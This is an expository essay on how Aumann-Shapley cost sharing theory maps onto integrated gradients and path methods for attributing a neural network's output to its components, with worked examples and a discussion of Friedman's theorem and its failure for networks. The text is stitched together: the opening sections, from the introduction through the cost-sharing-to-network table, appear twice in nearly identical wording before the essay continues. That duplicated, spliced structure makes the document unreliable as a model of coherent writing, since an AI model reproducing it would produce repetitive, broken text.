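# What Aumann-Shapley Cost Sharing Theory Implies for Attributing Behavior to Model Components

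## How did a rule for sharing costs become a way to explain neural networks?

Cost sharing theory is a branch of economics that studies how to divide a joint cost among the goods or people that caused it. In machine learning, attribution is the problem of dividing a neural network's output among the parts that produced it. (A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units.) The two problems have almost the same mathematical form. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, is a cost sharing rule that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Economists have since proved which sets of properties only that rule satisfies and which properties no rule can combine. Researchers who study networks have borrowed both the rule and the theorems,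 but it is an open question whether the theorems still hold for networks.

### Dividing a joint cost

A cost sharing problem consists of a list of goods numbered 1 to n, a demand xᵢ for each good, and a cost function C that gives the cost of producing any bundle of them. Demands are never negative, producing nothing costs nothing, and in the standard version the cost never falls when a demand rises. A cost sharing rule assigns each good a share of the total cost, and the shares must add up to C(x₁, …, xₙ). Choosing the shares is hard when goods compete for something they all use, because the total is then no longer a sum of separate costs for each good.

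*An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) gives a small example. Two depots hold 20 loads each, and destinations A and B need 20 loads each. Shipping a load from the first depot costs 10 to A and 15 to B. Shipping one from the second depot costs 1,000 to A and 1,500 to B. The cheapest plan sends the first depot's stock to B and the second depot's stock to A, for a total of 20,300. If each destination paid for its own shipments, A would pay 20,000 and B would pay 300. Yet A is cheaper to reach from either depot, and it receives the expensive loads only because sending them to B would cost even more.

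Shapley had a general method for such cases. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, traces the whole literature back to his contribution of 1953, which deals with games in which each player either takes part or stays out. A function v gives the cost v(S) of serving any set S of players. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and charge each one the amount by which the cost rises on arrival. The average of that charge over all orders is the player's Shapley value:

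φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out player i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition.

In the shipping case, serving A alone would cost 200 and serving B alone 300. If A is added first, its share is 200 and B's is the remaining 20,100. If B is added first, its share is 300 and A's is 20,000. The averages are 10,100 for A and 10,200 for B, so A, which is cheaper to reach, now has a slightly smaller share.

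That calculation treats each destination as a single player whose loads are either all included or all left out. Economists call this the Shapley-Shubik rule. In general, the rule starts with a function f, a list x of actual values and a list x′ of starting values. It defines v(S) as the value of f when the members of S are set to their actual values and everything else is set to its starting value, and then takes the Shapley value of v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the machine learning version Baseline Shapley.

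The alternative is to let all the demands grow gradually and together. Aumann and Shapley (1974), in *Values of non-atomic games*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, no one of whom has any weight alone. Samet and colleagues explain the use of this for costs with a heap of corn of several types: treat the whole heap as a continuum of tiny players, and let the price of each type be the value of one unit of it. The resulting formula is the Aumann-Shapley rule:

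φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is a partial derivative, the rate at which f changes when only xᵢ changes. For a cost function, this is the marginal cost of good i. As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the starting values to the actual ones. In a cost problem the starting values are all zero, so every demand is half met when t = 1/2. The integral is the average marginal cost of good i along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the amount of the good.

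For the two destinations, the first depot can supply everything until half the demand is met, and the marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B. After that, an extra load for A comes from the second depot at 1,000. An extra load for B comes from the first depot at 15 but moves one of A's loads to the second depot, which adds 990, so it costs 1,005. Averaging the two halves gives 505 per load for A and 510 for B, or 10,100 and 10,200 in total. These totals match the Shapley-Shubik figures only by coincidence. If A needs only 10 loads, the Aumann-Shapley rule charges A 3,400 and B 6,900, while the Shapley-Shubik rule charges them 5,050 and 5,250.

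Moulin relates each rule to a way of rationing a scarce good. The Aumann-Shapley rule corresponds to giving everyone the same fraction of what they claim, and the Shapley-Shubik rule to serving people in full in random order. A third rule, the serial rule, corresponds to giving everyone equal amounts until their claims are met.

### From telephone bills to image classifiers

Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, introduced their theory when economists were beginning to use non-atomic games to model mass phenomena. Its first practical use was in setting telephone rates. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal telephone billing rates a novel application of non-atomic game theory*, considered a service that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users have to pay for. They used the value of a non-atomic game to find rates that were fair and covered all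 costs. The paper also works through the computations for an actual case. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills, according to Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*.

The justification still relied on the theory of infinite games. In 1982, Billera and Heath, in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, and Mirman and Tauman, working independently, justified the rule more directly. Each pair wrote down a short list of axioms about costs and quantities and proved that the Aumann-Shapley rule is the only procedure that satisfies them. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, describes the resulting prices as the natural extension of average-cost pricing. With one good, the price of each unit is the average cost, and the axioms extend that practice to any number of goods.

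Nearly thirty years later, Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, used the same mathematics to divide a change in any quantity, not just a cost, among the changes in the variables behind it. In their example, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount it buys, the price per unit and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The Aumann-Shapley formula multiplies each variable's change by the partial derivative for that variable, averaged over the whole change. This attributes about 8.6 of the rise to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. Using the partial derivatives at the final values instead gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5.

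For a product like this one, the Shapley-Shubik rule gives the same three numbers. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two rules always agree when the function is a sum of products, with each variable appearing at most once in each product, plus any terms that involve only one variable. For every other function, they disagree somewhere. Neural networks rarely have such a simple form, so the choice of rule matters a good deal for them.

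Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied Aumann-Shapley cost sharing to deep networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They wanted to know which pixels of an image, or which words of a text, were responsible for a network's prediction. Many earlier methods used the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output at the actual input. The gradient can miss an effect altogether. For example, a network with one input x might have an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit, even though the output changed only because x moved from 0 to 2. Averaging the gradient along the line from 0 to 2 gives one half, and multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives x the full credit of 1.

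They named this average integrated gradients and pointed out that it was the Aumann-Shapley rule. The gradient alone corresponds to marginal-cost pricing in economics. Samet and Tauman had shown that marginal-cost pricing satisfies the same axioms as the Aumann-Shapley rule, except the requirement that the shares cover the cost.

Part of the method's appeal was that Sundararajan and colleagues could approximate its integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. The Shapley-Shubik rule averages over every order of the inputs, and a 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, so there are far too many orders to compute. A researcher can sample a few orders, but each one still takes 10,000 runs of the network.

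### Taking the rule inside

In its original form, integrated gradients credits the inputs of a network. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, apply the same formula to internal parts. The idea of crediting such parts with tools from cost sharing is older than integrated gradients. *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004), by Keinan, Sandbank, Hilgetag and colleagues, had already cited Billera and colleagues.

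An activation is a number that some part of the network computes on a particular input. A component is any internal part that can receive credit. It may be a neuron, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a learned feature. An attention head is a unit in a language model that carries information from one word's position to another. A learned feature is a pattern of activations that researchers have extracted because it seems to track some concept. Neurons and learned features have one activation each. Heads and layers have many, and under the Aumann-Shapley rule each one's credit is the sum of its activations' credits.

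To apply the formula, a researcher fixes an input and picks, say, all the neurons in one layer. If all information has to pass through that layer, the rest of the network is a function f from the layer's activations to the output. The output has to be a single number, such as the score a language model gives to a particular next word. The researcher also needs a baseline, which is a set of reference activations for comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the common baselines for inputs: all zeros, the average over the data, a random training example, or a blurred copy of the image. Similar choices exist for activations. The rest of the calculation is the same as for corn and telephones.

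Many researchers use a cruder method called ablation. They replace one component's activation with its baseline value, leave the rest of the layer alone, and measure how much the output changes. In the shipping case, this would mean cancelling A's order and measuring the savings.

| In cost sharing | In a network |
|---|---|
| Good or customer | Component |
| Demand | Activation on the input under study |
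| Zero demand | Baseline activation |
| Cost function | The part of the network that leads from the components to one output number |
| Total cost | Output minus the output at the baseline |
| Marginal cost | Partial derivative of the output, one entry of the gradient |
| Cost share | Credit |
| Price per unit | Credit divided by the component's distance from its baseline |
| Shares cover the cost | Completeness: credits add up to the total change in output |
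| Cost saved by cancelling one order | Effect of ablating one component |

The match is close but imperfect. A cost function never decreases when demand increases, but a network's output can rise or fall, so credits can be negative. Sun and Sundararajan accept negative credits for attribution, although a negative cost share would make no sense to them. The baseline is a harder problem, and I think the hardest in the table, because a customer who orders nothing is familiar, while a neuron held at zero may be in a state that the network never produces on its own.

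## How did a rule for sharing costs become a way to explain neural networks?

Cost sharing theory is a branch of economics that studies how to divide a joint cost among the goods or people that caused it. Attribution is the machine learning problem of dividing a neural network's output among the parts that produced it. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. The two problems have almost the same mathematical form. Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, is a cost sharing rule that the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Economists have since proved that only this rule has certain combinations of properties, and that no rule has certain others. Researchers who study neural networks have borrowed these theorems along with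 the rule, but it is unclear whether the theorems apply to networks.

### Dividing a joint cost

A cost sharing problem consists of a list of goods numbered 1 to n, a demand xᵢ for each good, and a cost function C that gives the cost of producing any bundle of them. Demands are never negative, producing nothing costs nothing, and in the standard version the cost never falls when a demand rises. A cost sharing rule assigns each good a share of the total cost, and the shares must add up to C(x₁, …, xₙ). Choosing a rule is difficult when several goods draw on the same resources, since otherwise each good could be charged its own separate cost.

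*An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) gives an example in which two depots hold 20 loads each and two destinations, A and B, need 20 loads each. Shipping a load from the first depot costs 10 to A and 15 to B. From the second depot, it costs 1,000 to A and 1,500 to B. The cheapest plan, which costs 20,300 in total, ships the first depot's loads to B and the second depot's loads to A. If each destination paid for its own shipments, A would pay 20,000 and B would pay 300, even though A is cheaper to reach from either depot. A receives the expensive loads only because sending them to B would cost even more.

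Shapley had a general method for such cases. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, traces the literature back to his contribution of 1953, which deals with games in which each player either takes part or stays out. A function v gives the cost v(S) of serving any set S of players. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and charge each one the amount by which the cost rises on arrival. The average of that charge over all orders is the player's Shapley value:

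φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out player i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed coalition.

In the shipping case, serving A alone would cost 200 and serving B alone would cost 300. If A arrives first, A pays 200 and B pays the remaining 20,100. If B arrives first, B pays 300 and A pays 20,000. The averages are 10,100 for A and 10,200 for B, so A, which is cheaper to reach, now pays slightly less.

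That calculation treats each destination as a single player whose loads are either all included or all left out. Economists call this the Shapley-Shubik rule. In its general form, the rule uses a function f, a list x of actual values and a list x′ of starting values. For any set S of inputs, v(S) is the value of f when the inputs in S take their actual values and the rest take their starting values. The rule assigns each input its Shapley value under v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls the machine learning version Baseline Shapley.

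The alternative is to let all the demands grow gradually and together. Aumann and Shapley (1974), in *Values of non-atomic games*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, no one of whom has any weight alone. Samet and colleagues explain the use of this for costs with a heap of corn of several types: treat the whole heap as a continuum of tiny players, and let the price of each type be the value of one unit of it. The resulting formula is the Aumann-Shapley rule:

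φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the partial derivative, the rate at which f changes when only xᵢ changes. If f is a cost function, this is the marginal cost. As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the starting values, which are all zero in a cost problem, to the actual ones. Every demand therefore gets halfway at the same moment. The integral is the average marginal cost along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the amount of the good.

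For the two destinations, the first depot can supply everything up to the halfway point, and the marginal costs are 10 for A and 15 for B. After that, an extra load for A has to come from the second depot at 1,000. An extra load for B comes from the first depot at 15 but moves one of A's loads to the second depot, which adds 990, for a total of 1,005. Averaging the two halves gives 505 per load for A and 510 for B, or 10,100 and 10,200 in total. The Shapley-Shubik rule gives the same figures, but only by coincidence. If A needs only 10 loads, A pays 3,400 and B pays 6,900 under the Aumann-Shapley rule, while they pay 5,050 and 5,250 under the Shapley-Shubik rule.

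Moulin relates each cost-sharing rule to a way of rationing a scarce good. The Aumann-Shapley rule corresponds to giving everyone the same fraction of their claim. The Shapley-Shubik rule corresponds to meeting people's claims in full, in random order, and the serial rule corresponds to giving everyone equal amounts, up to the size of their claims.

### From telephone bills to image classifiers

Aumann and Shapley (1968) introduced their theory in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, when such games were attracting attention as models of mass phenomena in economics. An early practical use was setting telephone rates. In *Internal telephone billing rates a novel application of non-atomic game theory*, Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978) considered services that an organisation buys in bulk and many small users have to pay for. They used the value of a non-atomic game to find rates that were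 fair and covered all costs, and they worked through the computations for an actual case. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal telephone bills, according to Samet and Tauman (1982) in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*.

The justification still relied on the theory of infinite games. In 1982 two pairs of economists, Billera and Heath in *Allocation of Shared Costs* and Mirman and Tauman in independent work, justified the rule more directly. Each pair wrote down a short list of axioms about costs and quantities and proved that only the Aumann-Shapley rule satisfies them. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, describes the resulting prices as a natural extension of average-cost pricing. With one good, each unit is priced at the average cost, and the axioms extend that practice to any number of goods.

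Nearly thirty years later, *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) used the same mathematics to divide a change in any quantity among the changes in the variables behind it. Its example is a firm whose spending on a foreign good is the product of the amount it buys, the price per unit and the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The Aumann-Shapley formula multiplies each variable's change by its partial derivative, averaged over the whole change. This attributes about 8.6 of the rise to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86. A simpler method, which uses the partial derivatives at the final values, gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5.

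For a product like this one, the Shapley-Shubik rule gives the same three numbers. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two rules agree everywhere when the function is a sum of products, with each variable appearing at most once in each product, plus any terms that involve only one variable. For every other function, they disagree somewhere. Neural networks rarely have this simple form, so the difference between the rules matters a good deal for them.

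*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) extended the idea to deep networks, to find which pixels of an image or words of a text were responsible for a network's prediction. The gradient, which lists the partial derivatives of the output at the actual input, can miss an effect altogether. For example, a network's output might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and then stay flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient method gives x no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 is the only reason the output changed. Averaging the gradient along the line from 0 to 2 gives one half, and multiplying by the change of 2 in x gives the full credit of 1.

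"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" named the method integrated gradients and noted that it corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley rule. The gradient alone also has an economic counterpart, marginal-cost pricing. Samet and Tauman had shown that marginal-cost pricing satisfies the same axioms as the Aumann-Shapley rule, except the requirement that the shares cover the cost.

The Aumann-Shapley method was attractive partly because it was practical to compute. Sundararajan and colleagues could approximate the integral with 20 to 300 runs of the network. The Shapley-Shubik rule averages over every order of the inputs, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which gives far too many orders to average over them all. A researcher can sample a few orders, but each one still takes 10,000 runs.

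### Taking the rule inside

Integrated gradients was originally a way to assign credit to a network's inputs. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, apply the same formula to internal parts. The link between cost sharing and the parts of a network is older than integrated gradients. Keinan and colleagues had already cited Billera and colleagues in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004).

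An activation is a number that some part of the network computes on a particular input. A component is any internal part that can receive credit, such as a single neuron, an attention head, the output of a whole layer, or a learned feature. An attention head is a unit in a language model that carries information from one word's position to another. A learned feature is a pattern of activations that researchers have extracted because it seems to track some concept. Neurons and learned features have one activation each. When a component has many, as heads and layers do, its credit under the Aumann-Shapley rule is the sum of its activations' credits.

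To apply the formula, a researcher fixes an input and picks, for example, all the neurons in one layer. If everything that reaches the output passes through that layer, the rest of the network is a function f from the layer's activations to the output. The output must be a single number, such as the score a language model gives to a particular next word. The researcher also needs a baseline, which is a set of reference activations for comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common baselines for inputs, including all zeros, the average over the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the image. Researchers can choose similar baselines for activations. The rest of the calculation is the same as for corn and telephones.

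In ablation, a cruder method, the researcher replaces one component's activation with its baseline value, leaves the other components in the layer alone, and measures how much the output changes. In the shipping case, this would mean cancelling A's order and seeing how much money that saves.

| In cost sharing | In a network |
|---|---|
| Good or customer | Component |
| Demand | Activation on the input under study |
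| Zero demand | Baseline activation |
| Cost function | The part of the network that leads from the components to one output number |
| Total cost | Output minus the output at the baseline |
| Marginal cost | Partial derivative of the output, one entry of the gradient |
| Cost share | Credit |
| Price per unit | Credit divided by the component's distance from its baseline |
| Shares cover the cost | Completeness: credits add up to the total change in output |
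| Cost saved by cancelling one order | Effect of ablating one component |

The match between cost sharing and attribution is close but imperfect. A cost function never decreases when demand rises, but a network's output can fall when an input rises, so credits can be negative. Sun and Sundararajan accept negative credits in attribution but hold that negative cost shares make no sense. The baseline is probably a harder problem. Cost sharing starts from zero demand, which is familiar, but setting a neuron to zero may create a state that the network never produces on its own.

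### One function, two answers

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two rules using the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two components, with values 5 and 1 and baselines of zero. The output is 6³ = 216 at these activations and 0 at the baseline, so there are 216 units of credit to divide between the components.

The Aumann-Shapley rule averages each partial derivative along the straight line, where the activations are 5t and t. Both partial derivatives equal 3(x₁ + x₂)², which is 108t² on this line because the activations sum to 6t. The average over t from 0 to 1 is 36. Multiplying this average by the change in each activation gives 180 for the first component, which changed by 5, and 36 for the second, which changed by 1.

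The Shapley-Shubik rule averages each component's contribution over the two orders in which the components can switch on. If the first component switches on first, it raises the output from 0 to 125, and the second adds the remaining 91. If the second switches on first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the first adds 215. The averages are 170 for the first component and 46 for the second.

Both rules derive from the Shapley value, which we can show by cutting the components into pieces. Sun and Sundararajan sketched the argument, and Sundararajan and Najmi repeat it for machine learning. If we split each component into m equal players, the first becomes m players of size 5/m and the second becomes m players of size 1/m. We then compute the ordinary Shapley value of all 2m players and add up the values for each component. The cost here is the cube of the total size W, so a player of size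 w has the Shapley value wW² + ½w(Q − wW), where Q is the sum of the squared sizes of all players. Since W is 6 and Q is 26/m, the first component gets 180 − 10/m and the second gets 36 + 10/m.

| Small players per component (m) | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley-Shubik) | 170 | 46 |
| 2 | 175 | 41 |
| 10 | 179 | 37 |
| 100 | 179.9 | 36.1 |
| Limit (Aumann-Shapley) | 180 | 36 |

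The same thing happens for any smooth function because of the law of large numbers. When very many small players arrive in random order, the first fraction t of them includes close to a fraction t of each component's players. The activations therefore stay near the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. A small player from component i arriving at that point changes the output by about (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m times the partial derivative with respect to component i at the corresponding point on the line. Each player is equally likely to arrive at any moment, so its expected contribution is the average of that amount over t. Adding up the contributions of the component's m players cancels the m and gives the Aumann-Shapley formula.

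The two rules have a common origin but divide the output of 216 differently. Integrated gradients gives the two components 180 and 36, while the Shapley-Shubik rule gives them 170 and 46. The function treats every unit of activation alike, and the first component supplies five of the six units, which supports the 5 to 1 split that integrated gradients produces. Sundararajan and Najmi call that result "a bit more principled". The argument for the Shapley-Shubik figures is that each is an average of changes a researcher can observe by switching whole components on and off, without setting any component partly on. Sundararajan and colleagues were less sure which rule to choose when they compared the two on min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with actual values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the first variable with the entire output of 1, the Shapley-Shubik rule gives each variable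 one half, and they found it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either.

Economists would settle such a dispute by agreeing on axioms, the properties that a fair rule must have, and finding which rule satisfies them. Sundararajan and colleagues tried the same for networks, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to their uniqueness claim and offers repaired versions. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

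That may be enough for a telephone bill, which is correct if it follows a rule that the people paying can accept. Someone inspecting a network for safety wants the credits to describe the network, and may well expect to predict from a component's credit how the output would change without it. Ablating the first component in the example lowers the output by 215, and ablating the second lowers it by 91. These effects add up to 306, so they cannot be shares of 216, and neither rule's credits match them.

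## Why do additivity and the dummy axiom lead to paths?

Integrated gradients and the Shapley-Shubik rule divide the output of (x₁ + x₂)³ differently, but both move the components from their baseline to their actual values. Integrated gradients moves them all together, and Shapley-Shubik moves them one at a time. Both credit each component with the change in output that its own movement causes. Economists have proved that every cost sharing rule with a few basic properties has this form. Machine learning researchers adopted the theorem in 2017, but it turned out to be false for neural networks unless one more axiom is added.

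### Friedman's theorem

A path γ is a continuous curve that starts at the baseline at t = 0 and reaches the actual values at t = 1. It is monotone if no component ever turns back on the way. The path method for γ gives component i the credit

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

Here γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which component i moves at time t. Multiplying it by the partial derivative gives the rate at which component i's movement changes the output. These rates add up to the output's total rate of change, so the credits add up to the total change in the output, and every path method satisfies completeness.

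The credits can depend heavily on the path. Suppose the function is x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual values are (1, 1), so the output rises from 0 to 1. If component 1 moves first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Component 2 then raises it to 1, and the credits are (0, 1). If component 2 moves first, the credits are (1, 0). Along the diagonal, each component gets ∫₀¹ t dt = 1/2. For any monotone path, component 1's credit in this example is the area under the path in a plot with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, so any split between (0, 1) and (1, 0) is possible.

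*Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) proves directly that a cost sharing rule satisfies completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The theorem assumes that no share is negative and that cost functions are continuously differentiable, equal zero at zero demand and never decrease when a demand rises. The average may include infinitely many paths, as an earlier working paper by Friedman notes. The weights on the paths may depend on the demands but not on the cost function.

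Additivity and the dummy axiom lead to paths partly because they make a component's credit depend only on the function's partial derivative in that component, along with the baseline and the actual values. If f and g have the same partial derivative in component i everywhere, then f − g does not depend on component i, so the dummy axiom gives that component zero credit for f − g. By additivity, its credits for f and g must be equal.

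The rest of the argument is easiest to see with two components that can only be on or off. Consider four functions, each equal to 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

| Condition | Credits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 is on | (1, 0) | Dummy axiom and completeness |
| Component 2 is on | (0, 1) | Dummy axiom and completeness |
| Both are on | (q, 1 − q) | Completeness, with q still unknown |
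| At least one is on | (1 − q, q) | Additivity |

The last row follows because "both" plus "at least one" equals "component 1" plus "component 2". Every non-decreasing function of the two switches that is zero when both are off is a sum of positive multiples of these four, so the number q determines the whole rule. Since shares cannot be negative, q lies between 0 and 1, and we can treat it as the probability that component 2 switches on first, which makes the rule an average over the two orders.

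In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) used the same kind of on-off functions for any number of goods in whole units. They showed that an additive rule corresponds to one unit of flow through a grid, from zero demand to the full demands. The flow into each intermediate point equals the flow out, so the total flow separates into paths.

They also showed that without the dummy axiom, the rule still goes from zero to the full demands in steps, but it may charge the cost of each step to anyone. For example, splitting every bill in fixed proportions is additive, and so is charging in proportion to demand. Moulin and Vohra compare this to postage, which is the same for rural and urban letters although they cost different amounts to deliver. That may be fair for mail, but it would be misleading as an explanation of a network, because a component that doesn't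 affect the output could still get credit.

### Why the theorem fails for networks

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman's theorem to claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Linearity is additivity plus the requirement that doubling a function doubles its credits. Implementation invariance means that credits depend only on the function a network computes, not on the network's design. The 2017 paper contains no new proof, only the remark that a cost sharing problem is an attribution problem with the baseline at zero.

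Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) objected in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that Friedman's theorem depends on banning negative shares, which attribution must allow because a network's output can fall. In the on-off example, only this ban keeps q between 0 and 1. Without it, q could be 2, and the credits for "both" would be (2, −1), which no average over the two orders can produce.

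Their counterexample uses the function x₁x₂ again, this time with actual values (1, 0). A monotone path from (0, 0) has to keep x₂ at 0, so both components get zero credit. Lundstrom and colleagues take a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

- As x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0 because x₁ is 0.
- As x₁ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises to 1, so component 1 gets a credit of 1.
- As x₂ falls back to 0, the output falls to 0, so component 2 gets a credit of −1.

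The credits (1, −1) add up to the total change of zero, and the method satisfies all the axioms on the 2017 list. But no average of monotone path methods can match this method, because x₁x₂ never decreases on the unit square, so monotone paths never give negative credits for that function.

The 2017 paper defines a path without mentioning monotonicity, so the detour could also count as a path method. Friedman's theorem would then not support the claim, because it covers only monotone paths.

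The claim still fails if scale invariance is also required. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan made a similar claim with that extra axiom in 2020, and Lundstrom and colleagues answered it with a path that goes once around the unit square before following the diagonal. For x₁x₂² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), this path gives x₁ a credit of −2/3 and x₂ a credit of 5/3, even though raising either component never lowers the output. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) still repeats the uncorrected claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, additivity and the dummy axiom.

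### Repairing the theorem

Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no component may get negative credit if moving any component from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the output, wherever the other components are between their own baselines and actual values. They used it to prove a version of Friedman's theorem for continuously differentiable networks, which states that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. They also extended the result to many networks with kinks, under conditions on how the paths meet the kinks.

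Lundstrom and colleagues turn the attribution problem into a cost sharing problem. They first show that the credits depend only on the function's values between the baseline and the components' actual values. If f and g agree in that region, then f − g and g − f are both zero there, and so non-decreasing. No component can get negative credit for either difference, so the credits for f and g must be equal. They then shift the baseline to zero and reverse the direction of any component that decreases. Finally, they add a linear function steep enough to make the whole function non-decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem, and subtract the credits for the linear function.

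For example, the function x₁x₂ − x₁ falls when x₁ rises, unless x₂ is already 1. Adding x₁ gives x₁x₂, whose credits between (0, 0) and (1, 1) are (q, 1 − q), with q between 0 and 1. The function x₁ itself has credits (1, 0), by completeness and the dummy axiom. Subtracting these leaves (q − 1, 1 − q), which is (−1/2, 1/2) on the diagonal. Component 1 gets negative credit, as it should, but the rule is still an average of monotone paths.

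Few networks are non-decreasing, so the new axiom rarely applies to a network directly, but linearity extends its effect to every other function. The axiom is hard to object to when components move independently, since there is no reason to give negative credit to a component that never lowers the output. It is less natural for conductance, which credits internal neurons as the network's input moves in a straight line. The neurons' activations may rise and fall along the way, which makes their path non-monotone.

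Sundararajan and Najmi had used a similar conversion in 2020, in a theorem meant to transfer all cost-sharing results to attribution. They assumed only linearity and scale invariance, which in their version also covers shifts of the zero point. They use scale invariance to move the baseline to zero and make all the actual values non-negative, then write the function as f₁ − f₂, where f₂ is linear and neither f₁ nor f₂ ever decreases. By linearity, the credits for the original function are those for f₁ minus those for f₂. For x₁x₂ − x₁, their construction gives f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₂ and f₂ = x₁ + x₂. Integrated gradients assigns (1/2, 3/2) to f₁ and (1, 1) to f₂, and the difference is again (−1/2, 1/2).

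The arithmetic is right, but f₁ and f₂ are cost sharing problems only in the sense that they never decrease. The economic theorems also assume that the rule gives non-negative shares, which linearity and scale invariance do not guarantee. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a one-variable rule that defines credit as the output at the baseline minus the output at the actual value. It satisfies both axioms, but for the function f(x) = x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, it gives a credit of −1.

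This rule has the wrong sign and fails completeness. The path that goes around the square satisfies both completeness and the dummy axiom, but it still gives negative credit to a non-decreasing function. Adding non-decreasing positivity also repairs the reduction theorem.

### What is still open

Without non-decreasing positivity, the axioms also allow non-monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured that every method with the original properties is an average over paths, monotone or not. They required the paths to have bounded length, because otherwise the average may not exist. For x₁x₂, each clockwise lap of the unit square adds 1 to component 1's credit and subtracts 1 from component 2's. Suppose a method averages over paths that make 2 laps with probability 1/2, 4 laps with probability 1/4, 8 laps with probability 1/8, and so on. The average credit is then +∞ for component 1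 and −∞ for component 2.

For functions with second derivatives, the conjecture fails without a further condition. We can modify integrated gradients for two components by moving an amount equal to ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ at the baseline from component 2's credit to component 1's. The credits have the same sum as before, and the method is still linear. If f does not depend on one of the components, the amount is zero, so the dummy axiom also holds.

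We can apply this method to f = sin(kx₁) sin(kx₂)/k, with a baseline of zero. The partial derivatives of f are at most 1 in absolute value, so a path of length L can give component 1 a credit of at most L. But the amount moved is k, which can be as large as we like, so no average over paths of bounded length can match it for every k. The conjecture therefore needs some form of continuity, such as requiring functions with similar gradients to have similar credits.

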